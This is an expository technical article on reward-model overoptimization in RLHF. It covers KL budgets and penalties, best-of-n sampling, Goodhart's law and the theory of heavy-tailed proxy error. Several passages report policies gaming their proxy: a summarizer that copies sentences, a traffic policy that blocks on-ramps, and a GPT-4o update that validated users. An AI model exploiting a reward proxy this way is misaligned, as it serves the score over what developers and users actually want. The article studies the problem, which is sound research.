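# Reward-model overoptimization: does the best KL budget track the quality of the proxy?

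## Proxy rewards, gold rewards and distance from the starting model

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to score well on an automatic measure of quality. At first the score and the quality rise together, but past some point the quality falls while the score keeps rising. The measure is usually a reward model, a second model that has learned from examples to predict which of several answers a person would choose. Training against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of chat assistants have relied on it since the early 2020s. Researchers chart the failure by plotting quality against how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, and the curve often rises and then falls.

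A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt, it therefore defines a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation is called a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper, treated the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The policy is the model being optimized, and the reference policy is the model it starts from, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

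### From comparisons to a proxy reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so the reward has to come from people, and people are poor at giving grades. In early experiments Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, so they asked for choices instead. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to a score r, this becomes

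P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how this trains a reward model. Developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number. They feed it a prompt with the response people chose, then the same prompt with the response people rejected, and adjust the weights to raise the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. After many thousands of comparisons, the numbers behave like scores. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding five points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference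 policy averaged zero.

The proxy reward is the score that training increases. The gold reward is the score that represents what the developers want. Depending on the study, it comes from human judges, a much larger reward model or a rule-based check of the answer. A larger reward model is itself a stand-in for people, but it is practical to query at every point along a curve.

The proxy can differ from the gold reward for several reasons. One is noise in the labels. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two large RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Labelers may also reward something other than what the developers intended. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and it became what they called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences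 from the source 98% of the time for the articles and 71% for the posts. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 84% of cases for the articles and 96% for the posts. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. In that experiment the reward model had learned the labelers' choices well enough, but those choices did not match what the developers wanted.

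The reward model's coverage is also limited, because it usually learns from responses that the reference policy wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Ziegler and colleagues gave this shift as a reason to keep collecting comparisons during training, and it is why distance from the reference policy matters here.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, generalizes this worry: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version, about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

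In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert goes through the company's account in *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the textbook. According to that account, a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the main rewards during training, while the offline benchmarks looked good and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version.

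### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, written K here. For one prompt it is

K = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y, π(y) is the probability of a response under the policy, and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

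Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a 50% chance, and after training the split is 90/10. The first response is now 1.8 times as likely as before, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.59. The second is one-fifth as likely, which gives −1.61. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms weighted by the new probabilities, 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. A 100/0 split would give log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this prompt. The divergence can be much larger when the response is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces a response once in a thousand tries, a policy that always produces it has a divergence of log 1,000, about 6.9 nats.

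For small changes to the policy, K grows roughly with the square of the change. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a K of 0.02 nats, and going from 50/50 to 70/30 gives 0.08. Many plots therefore put the square root of K, written d, on the horizontal axis. KL divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the 90/10 example from 0.37 nats to 0.51, so K is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although researchers often call it one.

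Nobody can sum over all possible responses of a real model, so engineers sample responses from the policy, compute each one's log-probability under the policy and the starting model, and average the difference. That difference is a sum over tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, so a long response can accumulate many nats from small changes in probability at each token.

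K measures all change from the starting model. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy could change in ways unrelated to the reward, which would raise K but leave both the proxy and gold rewards unchanged. A small, well-targeted change could also alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats to K. K is therefore a reasonable measure for comparisons within one optimization method, but a doubtful one for comparisons between methods.

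### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize a proxy involves no training. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score them all with the reward model and keep the top one. This is best-of-n sampling, and the person who runs it is in effect using a new policy, one that produces high-scoring responses more often. Its distance from the reference policy has a well-known formula:

K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

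The formula follows from ranks alone. Each response has a rank u, between 0 and 1, for its proxy reward among everything the reference policy might write. The rank is uniform for a single draw and has density n·u^(n−1), concentrated near 1, for the best of n draws. The KL divergence between these two densities is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u under the best-of-n density, and that average is −1/n. The divergence depends only on n, so we can place best-of-n on the horizontal axis without measuring the KL.

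KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so the formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only about 5.9 for n = 1,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization had typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same KL.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound on the KL. The derivation assumes that no response is ever sampled twice. If the reference policy splits 50/50 between two responses and the proxy favors one of them, best-of-16 picks the favorite almost every time. The true KL is then 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8. As n grows, the formula's value increases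 without limit while the true KL stays at 0.69. The error is small when repeats are unlikely, which holds for most long, open-ended answers. It is large for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Published best-of-n curves that rely on the formula can therefore overstate the KL but never understate it, so the true trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as the curves show.

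### Penalty and budget

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, and it can move much farther than best-of-n. With nothing to hold it back it heads for a dead end. The policy with the highest average proxy reward always gives the single top-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. So the usual objective subtracts a charge for distance:

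average proxy reward − λ · K.

The KL penalty coefficient λ is a price, in points of reward per nat. (Most papers write it β.) The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

The optimal policy is the starting model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its proxy reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by −λ gives the KL divergence between the policy and this tilted distribution, plus a constant. Maximizing the objective therefore minimizes the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal.

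If the proxy scores one response 1 and the other 0 in the two-response example, a penalty weight of λ = 1 gives a 73/27 split and a K of 0.11. At λ = 0.46 the split is about 90/10 and K is 0.37, and at λ = 0.2 the split is 99/1 and K is 0.65.

A KL budget sets a ceiling on K instead of penalizing it, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest proxy reward under that ceiling. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that each ceiling has one optimal policy, which has the same tilted form, with the tilt just strong enough for K to reach the ceiling. In the example, a budget of 0.37 nats gives the same 90/10 policy as λ = 0.46. Gradually lowering λ produces the same optimal policies, in the same order, as gradually raising the ceiling. These policies depend only on the proxy and the reference policy, not on the gold reward.

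The λ equivalent to a given budget depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, λ must double to keep the policy unchanged, but the budget in nats stays the same. A single λ for all prompts is equivalent to a budget on the average K across prompts, so some prompts will use more than others. Yang and colleagues limit K on each prompt separately, which in effect gives each prompt its own λ.

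Real training runs also stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ and different random seeds could end at quite different values of K, which made them hard to compare. To keep K near a chosen budget, they used a controller that raised λ slightly when K was above the target and lowered it when K was below. They set the target at 10 nats for writing cheerful text and 6 nats for writing vivid description. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but notes in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents leave it out.

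In theory, best-of-n produces nearly the same set of policies. Yang and colleagues proved this for long responses under the strong assumptions that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines the same comparison for models in which a token depends on earlier ones.

### The hump

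As K grows from zero, the proxy and gold rewards at first rise together, because the responses that the proxy scores highly are mostly better. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy and peaks at some distance K*. Beyond K*, the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues drew the first systematic curves of this kind in 2022, with a large reward model as the gold standard.

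Overoptimization differs from overfitting, the more familiar hazard in machine learning. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so a held-out set exposes the problem. Lambert points out that an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts. Only the gold reward shows the decline, and it is impractical to measure continuously in ordinary training, so developers have to choose λ or a KL budget without seeing where the gold reward peaks.

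The location of the peak therefore matters in practice. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support, which presumes that better data allows more distance from the reference policy. This is a natural assumption if we limit K because the proxy can be misleading far from that policy, but it is less obviously right if moving away from a default has a drawback of its own.

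## Two reasons to limit KL and what each predicts

The idea that departing from a default takes resources, whatever the outcome, predates RLHF for language models. It comes from research on bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon began in the 1950s to study decisions by agents with limited time, memory or energy. Under classical decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, however much effort it takes to find. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it finished comparing every escape route.

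*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that searches until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An outside observer can then describe its choices as a trade-off between utility and effort. The paper rejects the alternative of having the agent subtract the effort of thinking from the utility and maximize the difference. Finding the best trade-off is another optimization problem, usually a harder one, and the effort of solving it would have to go into a further trade-off, and so on without end.

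### What KL is said to cost

The theory starts from a simple search. An agent draws options at random from its default behavior until one lands in a target set. If the target has probability p under the default, the search takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues then ask what the cost of narrowing the default down to the target could look like. They require that it depend only on p, that it be higher for rarer targets, and that costs add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a logarithm meets these conditions:

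cost = −λ · log p = λ · log(average number of draws).

For a target with a probability of one in a thousand, the search takes 1,000 draws on average and the cost is 6.9λ. Here λ is a price that converts nats into units of reward. (Ortega and colleagues use its inverse, which they call the inverse temperature.)

Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper adds a physical argument. Compressing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log p. Ortega and Braun argue that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions follows the same law but takes more work per nat. The work per nat therefore depends on the physical system, even though the number of nats depends only on the probabilities.

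Most decisions shift probability from some options to others rather than ending in a sharply defined target set. The information required for such a shift is K, the KL divergence from the default. The agent's objective is then the average reward minus λK, the same as in RLHF. This objective is called the free energy, after a quantity of the same form in statistical physics. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had already described K as the penalty for moving away from an "initial default policy". When λ is very high, the agent stays with its default, and as λ approaches zero, it becomes the classical maximizer.

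Rejection sampling gives the cost a concrete meaning. The agent draws a response y from the reference policy and accepts it with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest available reward. It draws again after each rejection. Ortega and colleagues prove that the accepted responses exactly follow the optimal policy for the free energy. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, an agent with λ = 0.46 always accepts the better response and accepts the worse one 11% of the time. It needs 1.8 draws on average, and its accepted responses show the same 90/10 split, with a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference policy.

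The logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59, so K is not exactly the logarithm of the number of draws. The logarithm exceeds K by the gap between r_max and the average reward achieved, divided by λ. That gap is never negative, so this method needs at least e^K draws on average. Going from 2 nats to 4 doubles a constant penalty per nat, but it multiplies this minimum number of draws by 7.4. A constant penalty per nat is therefore a penalty on the logarithm of computation, and the cost to a developer who pays for each sample rises much faster.

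A penalty on each draw can produce a best stopping point even when the reward has no error. Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper describes an agent that draws numbers between 1 and 10 and keeps the largest. The expected maximum rises with each draw, but by less each time. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best sample size is 35, which corresponds to a KL of at most 2.6 nats under the best-of-n formula.

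KL is one of many functions that can measure such a cost. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, define an elementary computation as a small transfer of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Any function that rises with every such transfer can serve as a cost. The resource used may be time, comparisons or samples, and the amount depends on the algorithm. For example, a search that halves a sorted list at each step needs far fewer comparisons than one that checks every item. They suggest that KL may represent the minimum processing cost, the part that a better algorithm cannot remove.

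The computation rationale for limiting KL applies most directly to best-of-n sampling, where every response requires extra computation. It applies less clearly to language models trained with reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's weights, so afterwards a policy at 10 nats takes no more computation per token than the reference policy. The extra computation occurs during training, and its amount depends on the optimizer as well as on K. Extending the rationale to trained policies therefore requires an assumption about how training effort grows with K.

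### Distrust of the proxy

In early work on RLHF for language models, Ziegler and colleagues listed three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also stops the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid, which is the proxy-reliability rationale. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. None of the three purposes concerns the amount of computation used.

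Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formalize this rationale as a theorem. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the behavior of a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal this failure.

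Their theorem gives a minimum for the gold gain, the improvement in gold reward over the reference policy. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold under the reference policy, then

gold gain / σ_gold ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

where each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. The χ² divergence is another measure of distance, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses, minus one. It punishes rare responses far more than KL does. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely enters the KL average as 6.9 and the χ² average as 999.

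Maximizing the right-hand side penalizes distance at a rate of σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²). This rate is 0.8 σ_proxy when the correlation ρ is 0.6, 0.31 σ_proxy when it is 0.95, and zero for a perfect proxy. On this view, the whole penalty is a response to error in the proxy.

The theorem concerns χ², so it supports the usual KL penalty only by analogy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend switching to χ², but their language-model experiment gives only weak support for the change. With the best setting of each penalty, the median gold reward was 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, against 16.37 for the base policy. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

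### The same policy from every derivation

With KL as the distance, both rationales lead to the objective "average reward minus λK", so they have the same optimal policy, proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ). A developer who uses λ to limit computation and one who uses it because they distrust the proxy will train identical models if they choose the same number. We therefore can't tell which of them is right from the policy's form or its success in practice.

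Researchers who study bounded rationality also use the formula for both purposes. Ortega and colleagues apply it to an agent that distrusts its model of the world. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, in which people bet on the color of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. Most people avoid the box whose mix of colors they do not know, even after the winning color changes, and no single estimate of the mix can explain both choices. The distrustful agent assigns bad outcomes more probability than its original model does, and KL limits how far these pessimistic beliefs can move from that model. The agent's distrust changes only its beliefs about the world, and it still takes its reward as correct.

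Korbak and colleagues offer a third reading, in which the formula is Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/λ) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then a standard method of approximate inference. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), λ sets the strength of the update, and a large λ gives a modest update. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for AI agents. This reading explains why the penalty preserves the variety of the original model, since a posterior normally keeps some probability on everything the prior allowed. It does not determine how strong the evidence should be. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing settings and does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to √K.

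### A worked example with Gaussian rewards

A square-root law follows if rewards have a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Multiplying this distribution by e^(r/λ) moves its mean up by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here gives K = σ²/(2λ²). Writing the shift in terms of K gives

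reward gain = σ√(2K).

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any reward distribution, the optimal gain is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The σ√(2K) formula is a special case. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no algorithm can achieve a gain above σ√(2K) when extreme rewards are no more common than in a Gaussian. Heavier tails would raise this limit.

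Real training can fall well short of the limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the exact limit for a summarization task and a safety task and compared several methods with it. Best-of-n came close at every K, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest K. The reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO and the direct preference method DPO stayed substantially below the limit.

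Now charge a price of λ per nat. The net value is σ√(2K) − λK. The first nats bring a large gain, later ones bring less, and the best K is where the gain from a little more K equals its price:

best K = σ²/(2λ²).

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the best K is 2 nats, where the reward gain is 2, the penalty is 1, and the net value is 1. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an imperfect proxy.

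| K (nats) | Reward gain | Cost at 0.5 per nat | Net value, perfect proxy | Net value, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | −1.60 |

The reward gain itself never falls. Only the net value has a maximum, and it has one even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

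### Why a larger budget for a better proxy proves little

As the Gaussian example shows, distrust need not be the reason for limiting K even if the best K rises with the quality of the proxy.

Let the proxy and gold rewards be jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ and the same standard deviation σ. Each point of proxy reward then brings ρ points of gold reward on average, at every level of the proxy, so the gold gain is ρσ√(2K). With the same price per nat,

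best K = ρ²σ²/(2λ²).

At σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, this gives a budget of 2 nats for a perfect proxy, 1.62 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.72 for a correlation of 0.6. The best budget tracks the quality of the proxy, even though the proxy doesn't become misleading at any distance. With a worse proxy, each nat yields less gold reward, so the best budget is smaller.

A training run with a KL penalty of λ on the proxy reward ends at K = σ²/(2λ²), regardless of the correlation ρ. To stop at the best K for the gold reward, the developer has to raise the penalty to λ/ρ. Both accounts call for a stronger penalty when the proxy is worse, but they differ as ρ approaches 1. The penalty then falls to λ, the weight given to computation, in one account and to zero in the other.

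How much the best K rises with the correlation depends on whether the developer pays per nat or per draw. At a fixed cost per nat, doubling the correlation quadruples the best K. At a fixed cost per draw, the increase is much smaller. For example, with a Gaussian proxy, σ = 1 and a cost of 0.01 per draw, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 1 moves the best number of draws for best-of-n from 22 to about 40, or from 2.1 to 2.7 nats. A budget that rose much faster than this would be hard to explain by the cost of sampling alone.

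In the same Gaussian case, the theorem from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a gold gain that rises and then falls, even though the actual gain keeps rising. For these policies χ² equals e^(2K) − 1, which grows exponentially with K. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is highest at about 0.6 nats and disappears at about 1.4. With a correlation of 0.99, it is highest at about 1.4 nats. The guarantee has to hold for every proxy with the given correlation, including those with the most harmful errors. A developer who cannot tell which kind of proxy they have might reasonably stop early, so distrust of the proxy can justify a KL budget even where the gold reward would not have fallen.

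For the gold reward to fall, the errors must be worse than Gaussian, for example because large overestimates are too common. Mroueh models this by assuming that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by at least some amount δ for every nat, measured along the policy that would have been optimal for the gold reward. If that policy is as far from the reference policy as the one actually trained, the ceiling on the gold gain becomes

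σ√(2K) − δK.

This is the formula for net value with overestimation, δ, in place of λ. If the ceiling is reached and computation also reduces net value by λ per nat, the best K is σ²/(2(λ + δ)²). With σ = 1, a best K of 2 nats is compatible with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0, with λ = 0 and δ = 0.5, or with λ = δ = 0.25. Someone who sees only the best budget cannot tell these cases apart, and both reasons to limit KL may well apply at once.

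Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the gold reward lost by optimizing a proxy. They describe the loss as growing exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/λ. The formula contains exponentials, but in the Gaussian case the loss is (1 − ρ)σ²/λ, which grows only in proportion to 1/λ. The gold reward continues to rise in that case, so the widening gap between what a perfect proxy and an imperfect one would achieve is not yet overoptimization.

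### Tests that separate the two

Four experiments would give different results under the two rationales.

1. Measure the gold reward with no cost subtracted and see whether it falls at large K. Computation cost alone predicts that it levels off. A fall means that further optimization of the proxy is doing harm.
2. Hold the price fixed, ideally at zero, and change the quality of the proxy. If proxy error causes the peak K*, a better proxy should move it outward. Computation cost predicts no peak at a price of zero, and at a positive price it predicts only the limited shifts calculated above.
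3. Optimize the gold reward itself. If distrust is the only reason for a limit, the limit should vanish. If computation is costly, a finite best K remains.
4. Keep the proxy fixed and change the price of computation. The best K should fall if computation cost matters, by a factor of four when the price per nat doubles in the Gaussian case. The peak in gold reward should stay where it is.

Laidlaw and colleagues have some evidence on the first and third tests. They trained policies on a flawed proxy without any penalty in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small grid world and RLHF. In all five, the true reward ended below that of the base policy. In RLHF, where a larger reward model served as the gold standard, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Nothing was subtracted from these figures for computation, so computation cannot account for the drop. In the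 other four settings, they also trained policies on the true reward, and those policies beat the base policy. They did not try this for RLHF because they found that the larger reward model could itself be exploited, so their study leaves the third test open for language models.

That test also needs a gold reward that covers everything the developer wants. If the gold reward measures style but not coherence, as labelers did in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, even a perfect model of the labelers' judgments would need a KL penalty to keep the text coherent. A penalty would also be needed to preserve variety, which a policy trained without one loses even with a perfect reward. So if a reason to limit KL remains, it need not be the amount of computation required.

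The fourth test requires changing the actual cost of each draw or training step. Changing the KL penalty coefficient in training is not enough, because a higher coefficient makes a run stop earlier on the curve without making computation more expensive or moving the peak in gold reward. The cost is easiest to change in repeated sampling with an imperfect checker, where the number of draws and the checker's error rate can vary independently.

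## When an imperfect proxy gives a best KL at all

If we count computation against the reward, every proxy has a best K, even a perfect one. Otherwise, a best K exists only if the gold reward peaks at some distance, and many imperfect proxies never produce a peak. Whether a proxy produces one depends on how large its errors can get and which responses have them.

### Independent noise

The mildest kind of error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, that both are Gaussian, and that both average zero under the reference policy. Gao and colleagues prove that a response with proxy reward c then has an expected gold reward of

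c · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has a gold reward of 1 on average. Selecting for a high score selects partly for good responses and partly for lucky ones. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, one of four types of Goodhart's law in their taxonomy. The multiplier is always positive, so the expected gold reward rises whenever the proxy score does.

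This is a special case of the Gaussian example in the previous section. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, the correlation is 0.71, so at every K the policy gains 71% of what it would gain with a perfect proxy. If the noise variance is nine times as large, the policy gains 32%. In both cases, a developer with unlimited computation should keep increasing K.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in their experiments, so they concluded that the noise must violate these assumptions or that something else also contributed. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that held in the training data breaks down outside it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

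### A calibrated proxy

In the Gaussian case, multiplying every score by the factor above turns it into an honest estimate of the gold reward. The same correction exists for any kind of error. Let D stand for everything the developers know, including the comparisons. A calibrated proxy gives each response its posterior mean, r̂(y) = E[r(y) | D], which is the average gold reward of that response given the data. For any policy π that the developers build from D,

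E[gold reward of π | D] = Σ π(y) · E[r(y) | D]

= Σ π(y) · r̂(y) = proxy reward of π.

The first line holds because D fixes the policy's probabilities, and the second holds by the definition of r̂. The equality holds at every K and for every optimization method. Raising the proxy reward therefore raises the expected gold reward by the same amount, and overoptimization cannot occur on average.

Here "on average" means across all the gold rewards compatible with the data D, weighted by a correct prior. D must include everything that shaped the policy, such as the demonstrations used to train the reference policy. A calibrated proxy can still be unlucky in a single project, but bad luck is a poor explanation if the gold reward falls repeatedly across datasets and training runs. Repeated falls show that the proxy has not been corrected for its own uncertainty.

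Aouad and colleagues use a version of this argument to prove their law linking the KL budget to the amount of data. In their model, a response that appears in no comparison has an expected gold reward equal to the overall average, so a policy gains nothing by moving toward it. An ordinary reward model scores such a response by extrapolation, without discounting the score for lack of evidence.

Calibration matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the gold reward has variance 1. A familiar response scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and an unfamiliar one scores 5 with a noise variance of 9. Their calibrated scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so calibration reverses their order. If the noise variance were the same for all responses, calibration would multiply every score by the same factor, and best-of-n would choose the same response as before.

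So if the proxy is calibrated, distrust of it is no reason to limit KL, because its scores already account for possible errors. But calibration is hard in practice, because developers would have to know how large the errors are on responses that the reference policy almost never produces, where they have the least data.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL budget cannot limit heavy-tailed errors in a proxy. Their first theorem is that if the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

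The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. These rewards all exceed t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) ).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the original policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy picks a response with a reward above 1,000,000 once in 10,000 tries. The average reward rises by 150, and the KL is only 0.003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same change would need about 100 nats to raise the average by 100.

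If the gold reward has thin tails, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot have improved much. For a Gaussian gold reward, 0.003 nats allows a gain of at most 0.08 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the proxy reward is enormous and the gold reward is no better than at the start. They prove that the construction also works for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. A small KL budget therefore gives no protection, because it still allows policies that exploit the proxy's error.

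A training run will not necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL will more likely grow together. They are more worried about a fixed KL target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once the KL reaches the target, a policy can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up some KL for them by giving up quality elsewhere.

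Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem. If the gold reward and the error are independent and both have thin tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The reason is that the exponential weight splits into two factors:

e^((gold + error)/λ) = e^(gold/λ) · e^(error/λ).

When the two are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of gold rewards. The policy earns the same gold reward as one trained on the gold reward itself at the same λ. Some of its KL goes to waste on the error, but the gold reward never falls. (The weights must have a finite average at every λ. Gaussian tails meet this condition, but exponential tails do not.)

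Heavy-tailed error has a different effect on best-of-n and similar methods, which keep the responses with high scores. Kwa and colleagues model these methods by keeping every response above a threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a much heavier tail, the average gold reward of the kept responses returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. It cannot drop below that value, because a better response is always more likely to pass. The gain in gold reward therefore rises from zero and falls back to zero, so it peaks at a finite K even with unlimited computation.

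El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the tail of the error determines the outcome of optimization. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies a thin-tailed goal with heavy-tailed error as a case of the strong law rather than the weak one.

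Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether the errors of actual reward models are heavy-tailed. The errors can't be observed directly, so they looked at the rewards, reasoning that thin-tailed rewards usually mean thin-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

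Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points despite being 13.35 nats from the chat model. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and results from two small reward models are weak evidence about other reward models.

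### Thin tails with dependent error

The tests leave a puzzle. If errors have thin tails and are independent of quality, the gold reward should not fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. (They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

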